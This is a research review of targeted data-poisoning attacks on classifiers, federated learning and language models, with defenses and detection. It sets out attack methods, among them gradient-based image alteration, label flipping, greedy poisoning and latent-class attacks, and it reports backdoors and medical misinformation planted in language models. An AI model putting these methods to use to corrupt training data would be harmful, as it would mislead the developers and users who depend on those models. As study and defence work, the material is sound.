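On a test of 10,000 images, the poisoned model makes 74 new errors on the 100 images in the cluster and about 129 on the other 9,900. The errors outside the cluster are spread so thinly that accuracy may not change much in any other group. A developer with a clean earlier model could well notice the two-point fall in overall accuracy. If the cluster's share is closer to 0.5%, based on the figure of 126 out of 25,000, the cluster contributes only 0.37 points and errors outside it account for most of the fall.

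But the figure of 1.3 is an average over the attacks on the five worst clusters, so the collateral damage of the 74-point attack could have been higher or lower. Some of the measured damage may also be ordinary variation between training runs. On film reviews, the mean collateral damage for the partly retrained model was −0.25 points, so the poisoned models did slightly better outside the target, and there is no obvious reason why poison should help.

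The attack on the fully retrained face model did the most harm to its target, but it was also the easiest to see in overall accuracy. If a group making up 1% of the data lost 50 points of accuracy and other inputs lost 2.9, overall accuracy would fall by 3.4 points. The same calculation for film reviews gives a drop of only 0.3 points. Jagielski and colleagues' claim that other inputs keep similar accuracy therefore holds better for text than for faces.

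### Harm to demographic groups

FeatureMatch can target people of one race and age group, so Jagielski and colleagues also discuss the attack as a threat to fairness. In one of their cases, accuracy on the attacked group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, and in another it fell from 100% to 60%. They don't say how many test images either result is based on, so the difference between the two drops may not be reliable.

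The fall in accuracy from 100% to 60% may rest on only two to four test images. The paper mentions a 40% error on one group of faces after adding 12 poisoned images, and a target damage of 40% at a rate of 200%. If these describe the same attack, the group had six training images. The test set was slightly smaller than the training set, so the group would have had about five test images, two of them misclassified. If 12 was instead the size of the group, it would have had about ten test images, four of them misclassified. With three correct out of five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 15% to 95%.

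The other case is better evidence, although its result is less dramatic. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, and the smallest number of test images that can produce both rounded figures is 116, with 106 correct before the attack and 89 after. That is at least 17 additional errors, unless the percentages are averages over several models.

Choosing the worst group after the test tends to exaggerate the damage. When an experiment covers dozens of small groups, a few will do badly by chance, and these are the most likely to be reported as the worst group. On UCI Adult, the worst FeatureMatch group lost 46.7 points at a poisoning rate of 100% but only 25.0 at 200%. More poison should not do less damage, so chance probably affected one or both figures. A fairer procedure would pick the worst group on one set of test data and measure its loss on another.

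The model in the face experiments received only pixels, with no record of anyone's race or age, yet wrong labels on one demographic group disproportionately harmed its performance on that group. The model must therefore have learned features that partly separate these groups.

Medical researchers have tested the same kind of attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) describes experiments on chest X-rays in which the attacker changed "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" for 5% to 100% of the positive images in one of 17 groups defined by sex and age. A model trained on these labels would learn to miss pneumonia in that group. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes a similar attack on lung-cancer predictions from CT scans, in which the labels of either men or women were flipped. The classifiers used embeddings, lists of numbers that a larger model had computed from each scan. As the share of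 flipped labels rose, the gap in error rates between the sexes approached its maximum of 1. When the researchers removed information about sex from the embeddings, the gap never exceeded 0.046.

This fits the account of local learning given above, because a model that can't tell men from women can't apply a false rule to men alone. But a small gap doesn't mean that the poison was harmless. Wrong labels on half the patients might make predictions worse for men and women equally, which only the error rates themselves would show.

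### What later work has added

In the largest follow-up, Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text data. They confirmed that label flipping can damage one subpopulation while leaving most of the model's performance intact, and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable. They changed the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones, so their poisoning rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. For example, flipping half of a group's labels gives the same proportion of wrong labels as adding one mislabeled example for each genuine one.

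*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) shows that wrong labels may not be necessary. The attacker used 20 photographs of one bird species to craft correctly labeled poisoned images for a CIFAR-10 model. The researchers measured success on other photographs of the same species, as a subpopulation attack requires. They regard this as harder than attacking a single object seen from several angles, because individual birds vary more.

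*(A)iSpy* (2026) describes the closest recent counterpart to the original attack, in which malicious code makes a model misclassify a named group, such as green cars, as birds. As in the earlier work, the model stays accurate on other inputs. However, the code runs inside the developer's own training system, where it can observe the data and interfere directly, so the result provides little evidence of what an outsider could achieve by submitting a hundred mislabeled pictures.

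Work on recommender systems shows that an attack aimed at one group can also affect others. *Spattack* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to promote a product to one kind of user, such as dietary supplements to older people, in a system trained by federated learning. It first adapts existing attacks that target all users, and finds that whenever the adapted attacks become more effective on the intended users, they also become more effective on everyone else. Recommendations for different users depend on shared information about the products, which may be why poison spreads more easily between users than between unrelated kinds of picture.

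Some attacks on fairness also need far more poison. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) compares methods for widening the gap between groups in how often a classifier gives them a favorable answer. In one comparison, the attacker adds as many examples as the original dataset contains, which few outsiders could do unnoticed. The gap in favorable answers also differs from target damage, since a model can give a group fewer favorable answers without becoming less accurate on that group.

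No one seems to have repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment exactly, with the same limits on the attacker's knowledge, or reported a direct failure to reproduce it. The nearest thing to contrary evidence is the finding in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, cited earlier, that wrong labels sometimes do little harm in federated learning. Later experiments support the general claim that poison can do most of its damage to one group, but the 74-point figure comes only from the original study.

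## Attacks aimed at a whole class

An attacker who poisons one cluster of similar pictures can pick a group that the model already treats much alike, but a whole class is usually more varied. A class of trucks might include fire engines, tankers and delivery vans, photographed from every side. Mislabeled tankers have little effect on how the model scores a fire engine seen from the front. Trucks also share features with cars, such as wheels, windows and a road beneath them, so poison that stops the network from associating those features with trucks can change its predictions for cars. When Zhao and Lao retrained models on poisoned images from a single class, predictions for other classes shifted too. They concluded that an attacker who wants to damage one class and spare the rest needs poisoned images from several classes.

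### Two goals and how to measure them

The version of Zhao and Lao's paper published in 2022 describes two possible goals for the attacker. One is to make the model assign every input to a single class, which they call the supplanter class. Their example is a military image classifier that reports every bird and plane as a missile. They measure success by the change-to-target rate, which is the increase in the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the supplanter class.

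This attack is easy to notice. In an extreme test, retraining an ImageNet model on only one altered image cut overall accuracy from 74.87% to 6.73%, with a change-to-target rate of 85.6%.

The other goal is to lower recall on a victim class while preserving it everywhere else. The measure here is the change-from-target rate:

change-from-target rate = class recall before poisoning − class recall after poisoning

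For the victim class, this equals the target damage. The attacker wants it high there and close to zero in every other class. (The equation printed in the paper subtracts the other way round, but its results count losses as positive, as here.)

### Strengthening the classes to be spared

A photograph of a truck raises the network's truck score most, but it may also raise the airplane score a little. To turn trucks into airplanes, Zhao and Lao work out how each pixel affects these two scores. They then shift every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the truck score and lowers the airplane score:

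poisoned image = x − ε × sign(gradient of [λ × airplane score − truck score])

Here x is the original image, ε sets the size of the shift and λ sets the weight of the airplane score. The attacker labels the altered image "airplane". If it still had some airplane-like features, the network could fit the wrong label by relying on those. With few of them left, the network has to treat truck features as evidence of an airplane, which should move the class boundary further.

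The attacker also takes the same number of images from each of the other classes, changes their pixels to raise the score of the correct class, and keeps the correct labels. Retraining on these images reinforces the model's recognition of the other classes while the altered truck images change the features that the classes share.

The attack assumes considerable access. The developer starts with a trained model and updates all its parameters on a small new dataset, to which the attacker can add images with labels of their choice. In the main setting, the attacker also knows the clean training data and the training procedure. Zhao and Lao say the method still works if the attacker knows only the model's architecture and original parameters, which the attacker could plausibly know if the developer starts from a public model.

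### The results on trucks

For CIFAR-10, the retraining set had 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. If the poison contained equal numbers from all ten classes, about 50 of the poisoned images were trucks labeled as airplanes and the other 450 were labeled correctly. In that case, wrong labels made up about 5% of the retraining set, but the attacker had to supply half of it.

Zhao and Lao compared their method with two kinds of label flipping. One labels all the poisoned images "airplane", and the other relabels only the trucks. The table gives losses in percentage points. Its last column averages the ten classes, which are roughly equal in size, so it approximates the fall in overall accuracy.

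| Attack | Loss of recall on trucks | Largest loss in another class | Average loss over ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all poisoned images "airplane" | 18.42 | 32.65 (deer) | 14.9 |
| Relabel only the trucks | 8.01 | 2.67 (dogs) | 0.3 |
| Altered images | 51.14 | 5.27 (deer) | 5.5 |

The altered images did little damage to any class except trucks. Recall on airplanes rose by 7.07 points, which offset part of the loss. Overall accuracy still fell by 5.5 points, which a developer would notice after a routine update.

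With less poison, the attack was harder to notice but also much weaker. When poison made up 10% of the retraining set, accuracy on trucks fell by 7.89 points and the ten-class average fell by only about 0.2. At 30%, accuracy on trucks fell by 28.6 points.

The advantage over label flipping also depended on the learning rate used in retraining. The results in the table come from a rate of 0.00001, at which each training step changed the model very little. At ten times that rate, relabeling only the trucks lowered their accuracy by 41.3 points, compared with 65.9 for the altered images, and no other class lost more than 3.21. An attacker who can't compute the pixel changes may therefore still do most of the harm by mislabeling trucks, if the developer uses a high enough learning rate.

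### One class in a thousand

On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao added 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones, and recall on the victim class fell by 62 points. With 1,000 classes of equal size, that drop alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

Overall accuracy may have fallen more than on CIFAR-10, because the attack controlled the other classes less well. The paper shows how the losses were distributed but does not report overall accuracy after this attack.

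Zhao and Lao suggest that the features of one class become harder to separate from all the others as the number of classes grows. A simpler explanation may be that at least 900 of the 1,000 classes had no strengthened image to protect them. Their method calls for equal numbers of images from every class, but 100 images can't cover 1,000 classes.

### Label flipping in federated learning

In federated learning, a malicious participant can attack a class by mislabeling that class in their own data, without altering any pixels or needing knowledge of the model. The experiments in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, described earlier, split the data randomly and equally among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server sent the model to five of them and averaged the versions they returned.

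The harm grew quickly with the share of malicious participants. When they relabeled dogs as cats, recall on dogs fell by 3.2 points with 4% of participants malicious, by 25.4 points with 20%, and by 49.5 points with 30%. With 40%, recall was zero.

If the malicious participants stopped after round 75, the model usually recovered completely. If they started after round 75, the damage varied from round to round, depending on which participants the server picked. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, final recall on coats averaged 51.5% when the last round included a malicious participant and 89.6% when it didn't. With five malicious participants out of 50, the chance that any given round includes at least one is about 42%. A developer who tests the model after one round but deploys it after a later one could therefore miss a large drop in recall.

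Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, ran a similar attack on an already accurate model that sorted simple drawings into ten classes. The ten participants, who had different amounts of each class, retrained only the model's final layer. Malicious participants relabeled their circles as donuts. The table is ordered by the share of circles they relabeled.

| Malicious participants | Share of training circles relabeled | Test circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
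|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

Five malicious participants had no effect, while a different group of three did some harm because they happened to hold most of the circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging the updates is roughly like training on everyone's data together, so the model labels circles "donut" only when most circles in the training data carry that label. The number of malicious participants is therefore a poor guide to the danger if they hold little of the victim class.

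When every circle was mislabeled, the share of circles classified as donuts rose by 97.2 percentage points. Circles made up a tenth of the test set, so overall accuracy should have fallen by 9.72 points, and it fell by 9.70.

The dog experiment did much more damage at lower poisoning rates, with 40% of the dogs relabeled being enough to stop the model recognising dogs. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The dog experiment trained the whole network from scratch, and even its clean model recognised only 69% of dogs. It also used five participants per round, so malicious ones could be a majority in some rounds. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, and their model had already trained on 403 of the 500 test circles, which may have made it harder to get the model to misclassify them.

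### Defenses judged by the victim class and by the average

Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a defense called FLTrust, in which the server keeps a small set of clean examples. In each round, the server trains on these examples and gives more weight to participants whose changes to the model point in a similar direction to its own. It also scales all the changes to the same size. With 1,000 clean drawings, FLTrust cut the share of circles classified as donuts from 12.6% to 0.8% when three participants were malicious. It never excluded anyone, but it reduced the three malicious participants' combined weight from 34% to 19%. When all ten were malicious, it made no difference to the final result.

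Some defenses look successful even when the model misses much of the attacked class. *GShield* (2025) reports experiments on network traffic records in which malicious participants relabeled one class. The defenses tested included Krum, an older rule that keeps the update closest to its neighbors. With 5% of participants malicious, Krum gave an F1 score of 0.974 and a recall of 86.3% on the attacked class. With 25% malicious, recall fell to 54.0% while F1 rose slightly to 0.975. On a second set of traffic records, the attack was easier to see in the F1 score, which fell from 0.789 to 0.711 as recall fell from 36.1% to 0.2%.

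*GShield* proposes a defense that kept recall at 83.7% in the first of these cases, with 25% malicious. The defense learns what normal updates look like during the first few rounds and later rejects unusual ones. This requires the first rounds to be free of attackers, as they were in the tests. An attacker who joined at the start could influence what the server accepts as normal.

By contrast, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, judge their defense by overall accuracy, average loss and computing time. In their tests, 40% of participants swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs. On CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data, the defense raised accuracy, averaged over all rounds, from 47.2% to 70.1%. Overall accuracy is a reasonable measure here because the attack affected every class, but the result gives little evidence of how well the defense would work against an attack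 on a single class.

Rahman and colleagues' method would probably have more trouble with an attack on a single class. Each participant reports how accurate the shared model is on their own labels, and the server penalises those below the average by the square of the gap. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on correctly labelled data. A participant who swapped every label would report close to 0%, but one who relabelled a single class in ten would report about 81%. The second gap is about a tenth of the first, so the penalty is about a hundredth as large. Honest participants with unusual data could easily fall nine points below the average too. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that someone who relabels only part of their data might stay near the threshold, and they don't claim to guarantee protection against this.

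Label flipping can also affect models that generate images. Shah and Ghosh (2026) studied generators that produce a picture for a requested label in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*. After poisoning, a request for one class can yield pictures of another. They found that this harm grows in proportion to the strength of the poison, while the deviation from the true distribution of images grows with the square of that strength. An attack a tenth as strong would do a tenth of the harm but cause only a hundredth of the deviation. Quality measures that ignore the requested label would therefore barely change under a weak attack.

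### Classes the system has no name for

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack using a hidden class that, unlike the victim classes in the attacks above, has no row of its own in the confusion matrix. The attacker takes examples of this class, which the system was never meant to recognise, and labels them as a class it knows. A system that identifies friendly vehicles, for instance, could learn to accept one type of enemy vehicle as friendly. The attack needs no trigger, because any new example of the hidden class can cause the error.

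To test this on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues hid one of the ten classes by removing it from the list of possible answers and labeling all its training images as a chosen class from the other nine. They trained a model for each of the 90 possible pairs of hidden and chosen classes. On average, the models assigned 93.4% of new images from the hidden class to the chosen class. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 77.2% of hidden-class images, and accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 74.0% for clean models.

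Some of these successes would have occurred without poison, because a clean model must also assign each unfamiliar image to one of its nine classes. Averaged over the nine possible target classes, it would choose the target one time in nine, or 11.1%. The poison therefore added about 82 points on CIFAR-10 and 66 on TinyImageNet. The dose was also large. Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, so half of the images labeled as the target class came from the hidden class.

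The usual tests can't detect this failure, because the test set contains no examples of a class the developer doesn't know about. Recall for the known classes can look normal.

Yang and colleagues propose a detector that examines the finished model without its training data. It needs a few clean images of each known class, 30 in their tests, and works in three steps:

1. For each known class, it finds which internal features the model uses to recognise that class and averages them to get a typical direction.
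2. It starts from 64 random images and gradually changes each one, looking for an image that the model classifies confidently even though its features don't match any known class.
3. It takes the confidently classified image with the weakest match. If the match is below a threshold, it flags the model and names the predicted class as the attacker's target.

The second step searches for an image z that minimises C(z) + βH(z). C is the average similarity between the image's features and the typical directions, with negative similarities counted as zero. H is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is low when the model is confident, and β sets the weight of H. A clean model should have few images that score low on both, but a poisoned model has learned a whole set of features that lead to a known class and don't belong to it. The images the detector found sometimes resembled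 the hidden class, such as cross shapes for airplanes and green textures for frogs.

Yang and colleagues scored the detector by AUC, which is normally the probability that it ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and theirs scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet. Two detectors designed for backdoors did much worse, scoring 0.60 and 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 and 0.60 on TinyImageNet. The test was stricter than usual because a detection counted only if it also named the right target class, so random guessing wouldn't score exactly 0.5.

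These scores are promising but are based on only ten clean models per dataset. A single false alarm changes the measured false-alarm rate by ten percentage points, which is too coarse to set a threshold for practical use. The CIFAR-10 score also varied between 0.81 and 0.89 depending on β, and the chosen value gave the highest score.

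## Which classes and groups are easiest to damage

At the same poisoning rate, some groups in these experiments lost most of their accuracy and others lost almost none. An attacker who can pick the most vulnerable group needs less poisoned data, and a developer who knew which groups were most vulnerable could test those first. Most research on what makes a target easy to damage studies groups within a class rather than whole classes.

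### Measuring difficulty

Jagielski and colleagues fixed the amount of poison and measured the damage. Rose, Suya and Evans did the reverse in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They fixed the damage and counted the poison:

difficulty = size of the smallest poisoned set that makes the model misclassify half of the group / size of the clean training set

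A difficulty of 0.02 means that the attacker must add two poisoned examples for every hundred clean examples in the whole training set, not just those in the group. Rose and colleagues required half of the group's members to fail because, when they required every member to fail, a few unusual members often determined the result.

No one can try every possible poisoned set, so they used the smallest one that a strong attack found, and the true minimum may be lower. The model was a linear support vector machine. The attack has three steps:

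1. The attacker trains several models that fail on the group but otherwise fit the clean data as well as possible. Each of these serves as a target.
2. The attacker adds poisoned examples one at a time, choosing the example on which the current model's loss most exceeds the target's, and retrains after each addition.
3. The attacker stops when the model misclassifies half of the group's test examples.

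The number of poisoned points an attack needs depends heavily on the choice of target. For one group, the attack succeeded with 87 poisoned points when the target fitted the clean data well, but needed 647 with a worse target. The attacker also has to know the clean data and the training procedure, so these results apply to a much better-informed attacker than one who simply flips labels.

A group that is easy to attack doesn't always lose much accuracy. A group that the clean model classifies with 55% accuracy has to lose only five percentage points to reach the 50% threshold, while one at 100% has to lose fifty. Rose and colleagues left out groups whose accuracy was already that low on the clean model.

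### Well-separated and overlapping classes

One study first generated 1,430 artificial datasets, each with two classes of points on a plane, and varied the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. It divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the points of one class within each cluster. This gave 12,317 groups on which a model trained on clean data didn't already fail.

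When the classes overlapped or had many random labels, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, the hardest group took 70 poisoned points to attack, a difficulty of 3.5%. When the classes were well separated, groups were harder to attack on average but varied much more in difficulty, from just over 5% to just under 36% in one dataset. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy even though a few groups can be attacked with about a seventh as much poison as the hardest ones.

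Rose and colleagues compared difficulty with four properties of each group: its size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and a quantity they call the loss difference. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty.

loss difference = loss on the clean data of a model that fails the group − loss on the clean data of the clean model

This matters because training minimizes the total loss on clean and poisoned examples together. For it to pick the model that fails the group, the poison has to favor that model by more than the clean data count against it. Suppose the failing model's total loss on the clean data is 300 higher, and no poisoned example can favor it by more than 2. The attacker then needs more than 150 examples. (This leaves out the small penalty that these classifiers also put on large weights.)

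Groups at the edge of a class are easier targets than groups in the middle because their loss difference is small. The other three properties don't capture a group's surroundings. In one dataset, two groups were similar in size, lay about equally far from the boundary and had perfect accuracy before the attack, yet one took half as many poisoned points to damage as the other.

Part of the correlation may come from the method. The attack steers toward the same kind of failing model that Rose and colleagues used to calculate the loss difference. Their article, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, explains that the attack reaches such a model sooner when the difference is small. But the argument about total loss applies to any attack on a model trained this way, so the correlation is probably not just a product of the method.

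### Why a group's description predicts little

Rose and colleagues found the same pattern in the UCI Adult census data, where only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. They used 15,682 training records and formed groups of low earners who shared up to three traits, such as occupation, sex and education. They then removed the groups on which the clean model already failed, which left 2,736.

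The online article compares two groups that the clean model classified perfectly. The attack needed 1,490 poisoned records for people who had never married, but only 281 for divorced people in craft and repair jobs. Group size could explain much of that gap, since the never-married group is far larger.

A closer comparison is between two groups of women in clerical jobs who differ only in the relationship status on their census record. Difficulty was 0.07 for those listed as "not in family" and 0.02 for those listed as "unmarried". In the online article, what appear to be the same two groups make up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training set, so the poison outnumbered the original group by about five to one in the first case and two to one in the second.

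The share of people with the same traits who earned more than $50,000 helped explain some of the differences. Rose and colleagues compared groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly. The higher this share was, the easier it was to make the model misclassify the low earners, because the high earners' correct labels already pulled the boundary in the attacker's direction. But difficulty still varied widely among groups where the share was between 20% and 30%. Rose and colleagues accept that a combination of group properties might predict difficulty better than any single one.

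The model's confidence gives some indication of how easy an individual picture is to poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* proposes scores based on the idea that inputs a model classifies confidently during training are harder to poison. One of these scores worked well on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had little poison. It was much less useful when poison reached 1% of the training set, because most attacks then succeeded, and it gave inconsistent results on TinyImageNet.

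### Larger models

Rose and colleagues tested only linear classifiers. Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels of half or two-thirds of a group's training examples and compared the effect on models of different sizes. They used UCI Adult, CivilComments (online comments) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). The table shows how much greater the target damage was in the largest model than in the smallest, averaged over groups. The increases appear to be relative, so a rise from 20 points of damage to 29 would count as 45%.

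| Dataset | Models | Half the labels flipped | Two-thirds flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Four sizes of BERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | Three sizes of ResNet, an image network | 0% | 22% |

Larger models are often more accurate before poisoning, so they could lose more points just because they start higher. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy after the attack. With two-thirds of the labels flipped, the largest text model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 groups. This is only weak evidence that size itself matters, since chance alone would produce 21 or more about one time in twenty.

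Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. One such group consisted of 314 nontoxic comments mentioning Buddhists. Flipping two-thirds of their labels lowered accuracy on that group by 2 points for the smallest BERT model and by 82 points for a medium-sized one. On large groups, the damage was about the same for all the models. On the smallest groups, it averaged only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs, whatever the model.

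Gupta and colleagues gave larger groups more poison, so their results don't show that small groups are safer. The group of 314 comments received about 209 wrong labels, or 0.08% of the training set. A group of 5,541 comments received about 3,694, or 1.4%, and lost an average of 79 points. On the medium-sized BERT model, the attacker could do as much damage to the smaller group with about an eighteenth of the poison. The difference in poison also helps explain why this study found more damage in larger groups while Rose and colleagues, who measured poison as a share of the whole training set, found no clear link between size and difficulty.

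The kind of data also seems to affect how much damage poisoning does. Among groups making up about 3% of the training set, damage reached 80 points on UCI Adult but only about 25 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because census records list a person's sex and education directly, while an image model has to infer traits such as age from pixels. The lung-cancer experiments described earlier show a similar pattern.

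Jagielski and colleagues also found that poisoning usually did more damage to larger models, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The two face models were the same network retrained to different extents (about 8,000 parameters against 134 million), and the two CIFAR-10 models also differed in their earlier training. On film reviews, the result depends on the version of the paper. At a poisoning rate of 100%, the figures given earlier for the five worst groups show slightly less damage to the fully retrained model, but another version reports damage of 12.9 points for that model and 2.9 for the partly retrained one.

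Newer tests of model size mostly concern language models and other kinds of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poison meant to make Google's Gemma 3 models favor particular public figures worked for more of those figures in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12- and 4-billion-parameter models. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) cites 2024 research in which larger language models also learned harmful behavior more easily, though Gupta and colleagues note that the Gemma 2 models in that research were an exception. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This suggests that larger models are at least no harder to poison.

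None of this work measures damage to a group of ordinary inputs. Such tests on classifiers from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so the evidence for a size effect in subpopulation attacks still comes mainly from Gupta and Jagielski's experiments.

### Rare groups and memorization

Larger models may be easier to poison because they can memorize more. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why accurate models have to memorize some examples at all. A class of bird photographs contains many species, poses and backgrounds, a few of them common and most of them rare. Any training set drawn from such a class will include many groups with just one example. Feldman defines how far a model memorizes an example as:

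memorization = P(model predicts the example's label | example in the training set) − P(model predicts that label | example removed)

A high memorization score means the model could not have worked out the example's label from the rest of the data. Memorizing a lone example helps only if similar inputs turn up later. With just one example, the training algorithm can't distinguish those that will help from those that won't, so it has to memorize both kinds to get close to the lowest possible error.

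Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their groups. A model that failed to fit them would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the lowest possible. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate is around 15%.

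*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that a mislabeled example looks just like a useful one from a rare group. If one label in a group of 500 is wrong, the other 499 show the error, but in a group of one the model has nothing to compare the label with and learns the mistake. Feldman made this argument about honest errors, but it also applies to poison. When a model has to learn a rare group from a few examples, a few false ones can mislead it.

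In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much a network's answer on a test picture depends on individual training pictures. They trained 2,000 ImageNet models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given picture with those trained without it. For 1,298 of the 50,000 test pictures, exactly one training picture had a strong effect, changing the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. In most cases the two pictures looked alike. One wrong label could plausibly make a model fail on such a test picture, but they only removed training pictures and did not test wrong labels.

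They also tried a faster version of the test on another image dataset, retraining only the network's last layer each time. This version failed completely to identify memorized examples, which suggests that most memorization happens in earlier layers. This is consistent with Jagielski and colleagues' results on faces, where retraining every layer almost tripled the damage to the five worst groups.

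Making a model memorize less might protect it, but can also make it less accurate. Feldman cites models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. These models reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained normally. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing less may also hurt performance on new inputs that models handle by combining memorized rare examples. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports that Feldman's theory has support in both image and text classification, but that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets.

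A rare group is probably most at risk when the model represents its members similarly, which would explain why Gupta and colleagues' smallest groups were hardly harmed despite being rare. Memorizing one member's false label probably doesn't always affect predictions for the others. Feldman assumes that a model's prediction for one member tends to match its predictions for the rest, but says only that neural networks are "likely" to behave this way. Thirty comments that mention the same religion may have little else in common, so a network can memorize thirty wrong labels without learning a false rule. By contrast, a network represents the faces in a ClusterMatch group similarly, and 29 mislabeled images lowered accuracy on one such group by 50 points.

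### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues simplified Feldman's model to work out how much poison it takes to mislead a fully local learner, which gives each subpopulation its most common label. They assume two labels and k subpopulations that don't overlap and that the learner can tell apart. They prove that for any training set of n examples, an attacker needs at most n/k poisoned examples to stop the learner from reliably keeping its original answers.

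Suppose 50,000 training examples are divided into 100 subpopulations. The average subpopulation has 500 examples, so the smallest has at most 500. If it has exactly 500, the attacker can add a copy of each with the opposite label, which adds 1% to the original training set. The subpopulation then has 500 examples of each label, and the learner can only guess which half is genuine. If all the original labels agreed, one more poisoned example would give the wrong label a majority.

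The theorem's second part covers an attacker who can't see the training set and so doesn't know exactly how many examples the smallest group has. If the group makes up a share α of the population, a random sample of n examples will almost never contain more than 2αn of its members, provided αn isn't tiny. For a group that makes up 0.2% of the population, 200 poisoned examples, or 0.4% of the training set, would nearly always be enough.

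Gupta and colleagues extend the result to any subpopulation, for an attacker who changes existing labels. In a group of 500 correctly labeled examples, changing 251 labels creates a false majority. By the same logic, a whole class made up of ten such groups would need a false majority in each, or 2,510 changed labels. Attacking a class therefore takes many more changes than attacking one group within it, at least against this kind of learner.

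### Where real systems differ

Real networks use what they learn from one group when classifying others. If a mail filter has learned from correctly labeled phishing that imitates 99 banks, it may recognize phishing that imitates the hundredth even when most of the labels for that bank are wrong. In the census data, the attack on one group of clerical workers needed about five poisoned records for each original record, whereas about one would have been enough to change a majority vote. Jagielski and colleagues likewise found that no group fell to 0% accuracy even with two poisoned examples for every genuine one.

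A group can also be easier to attack when the classes overlap. Rose and colleagues' artificial datasets had 2,000 points in 16 clusters, an average of 125 per cluster. When the classes overlapped, 70 poisoned points were enough for even the hardest group in the example above, because the data did little to hold the model's boundary in place. When the classes were well separated, the attack took from about 100 to over 700 poisoned points, depending on the group's surroundings.

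The theorem is also limited to defenses that work automatically from the training examples and their labels. A person who read a few of the thousand conflicting examples could see which labels were wrong. A record of who submitted each example might also show which labels to trust. Jagielski and colleagues suggest testing the model on a diverse, carefully labeled set of examples, but whoever assembles that set has to know which groups an attacker might choose.

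## Damage confined to one topic or file type in language models and malware detectors

The developer of an image classifier can list its classes and check each one, but a language model has no list of classes. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and people use it to write about anything. The closest equivalent to a victim class is a topic such as vaccines, a language such as Portuguese, or a type of request such as asking which drug a patient should take.

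Developers usually score language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. As with a classifier, damage to a topic that few questions cover barely lowers the score. Suppose a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and poisoning makes the model miss five vaccine questions it used to get right. The score falls by 0.5 percentage points. If the model answers about 80% of questions correctly, testing it on a different 1,000 questions would typically change the score by more than that. A benchmark written entirely in English can't detect damage that affects only the model's answers in Portuguese.

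Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, whereas patients ask open questions and get a few paragraphs back. A model might pick the right option and still write dangerous advice, so even a benchmark with plenty of vaccine questions could miss the harm.

### False medical articles in the training data

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this by corrupting the Pile, a large text collection that many developers have used to train language models. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles, substituted these for 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields, and trained models on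 the result.

The models became more likely to repeat misinformation about the attacked topics. They also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not attacked.

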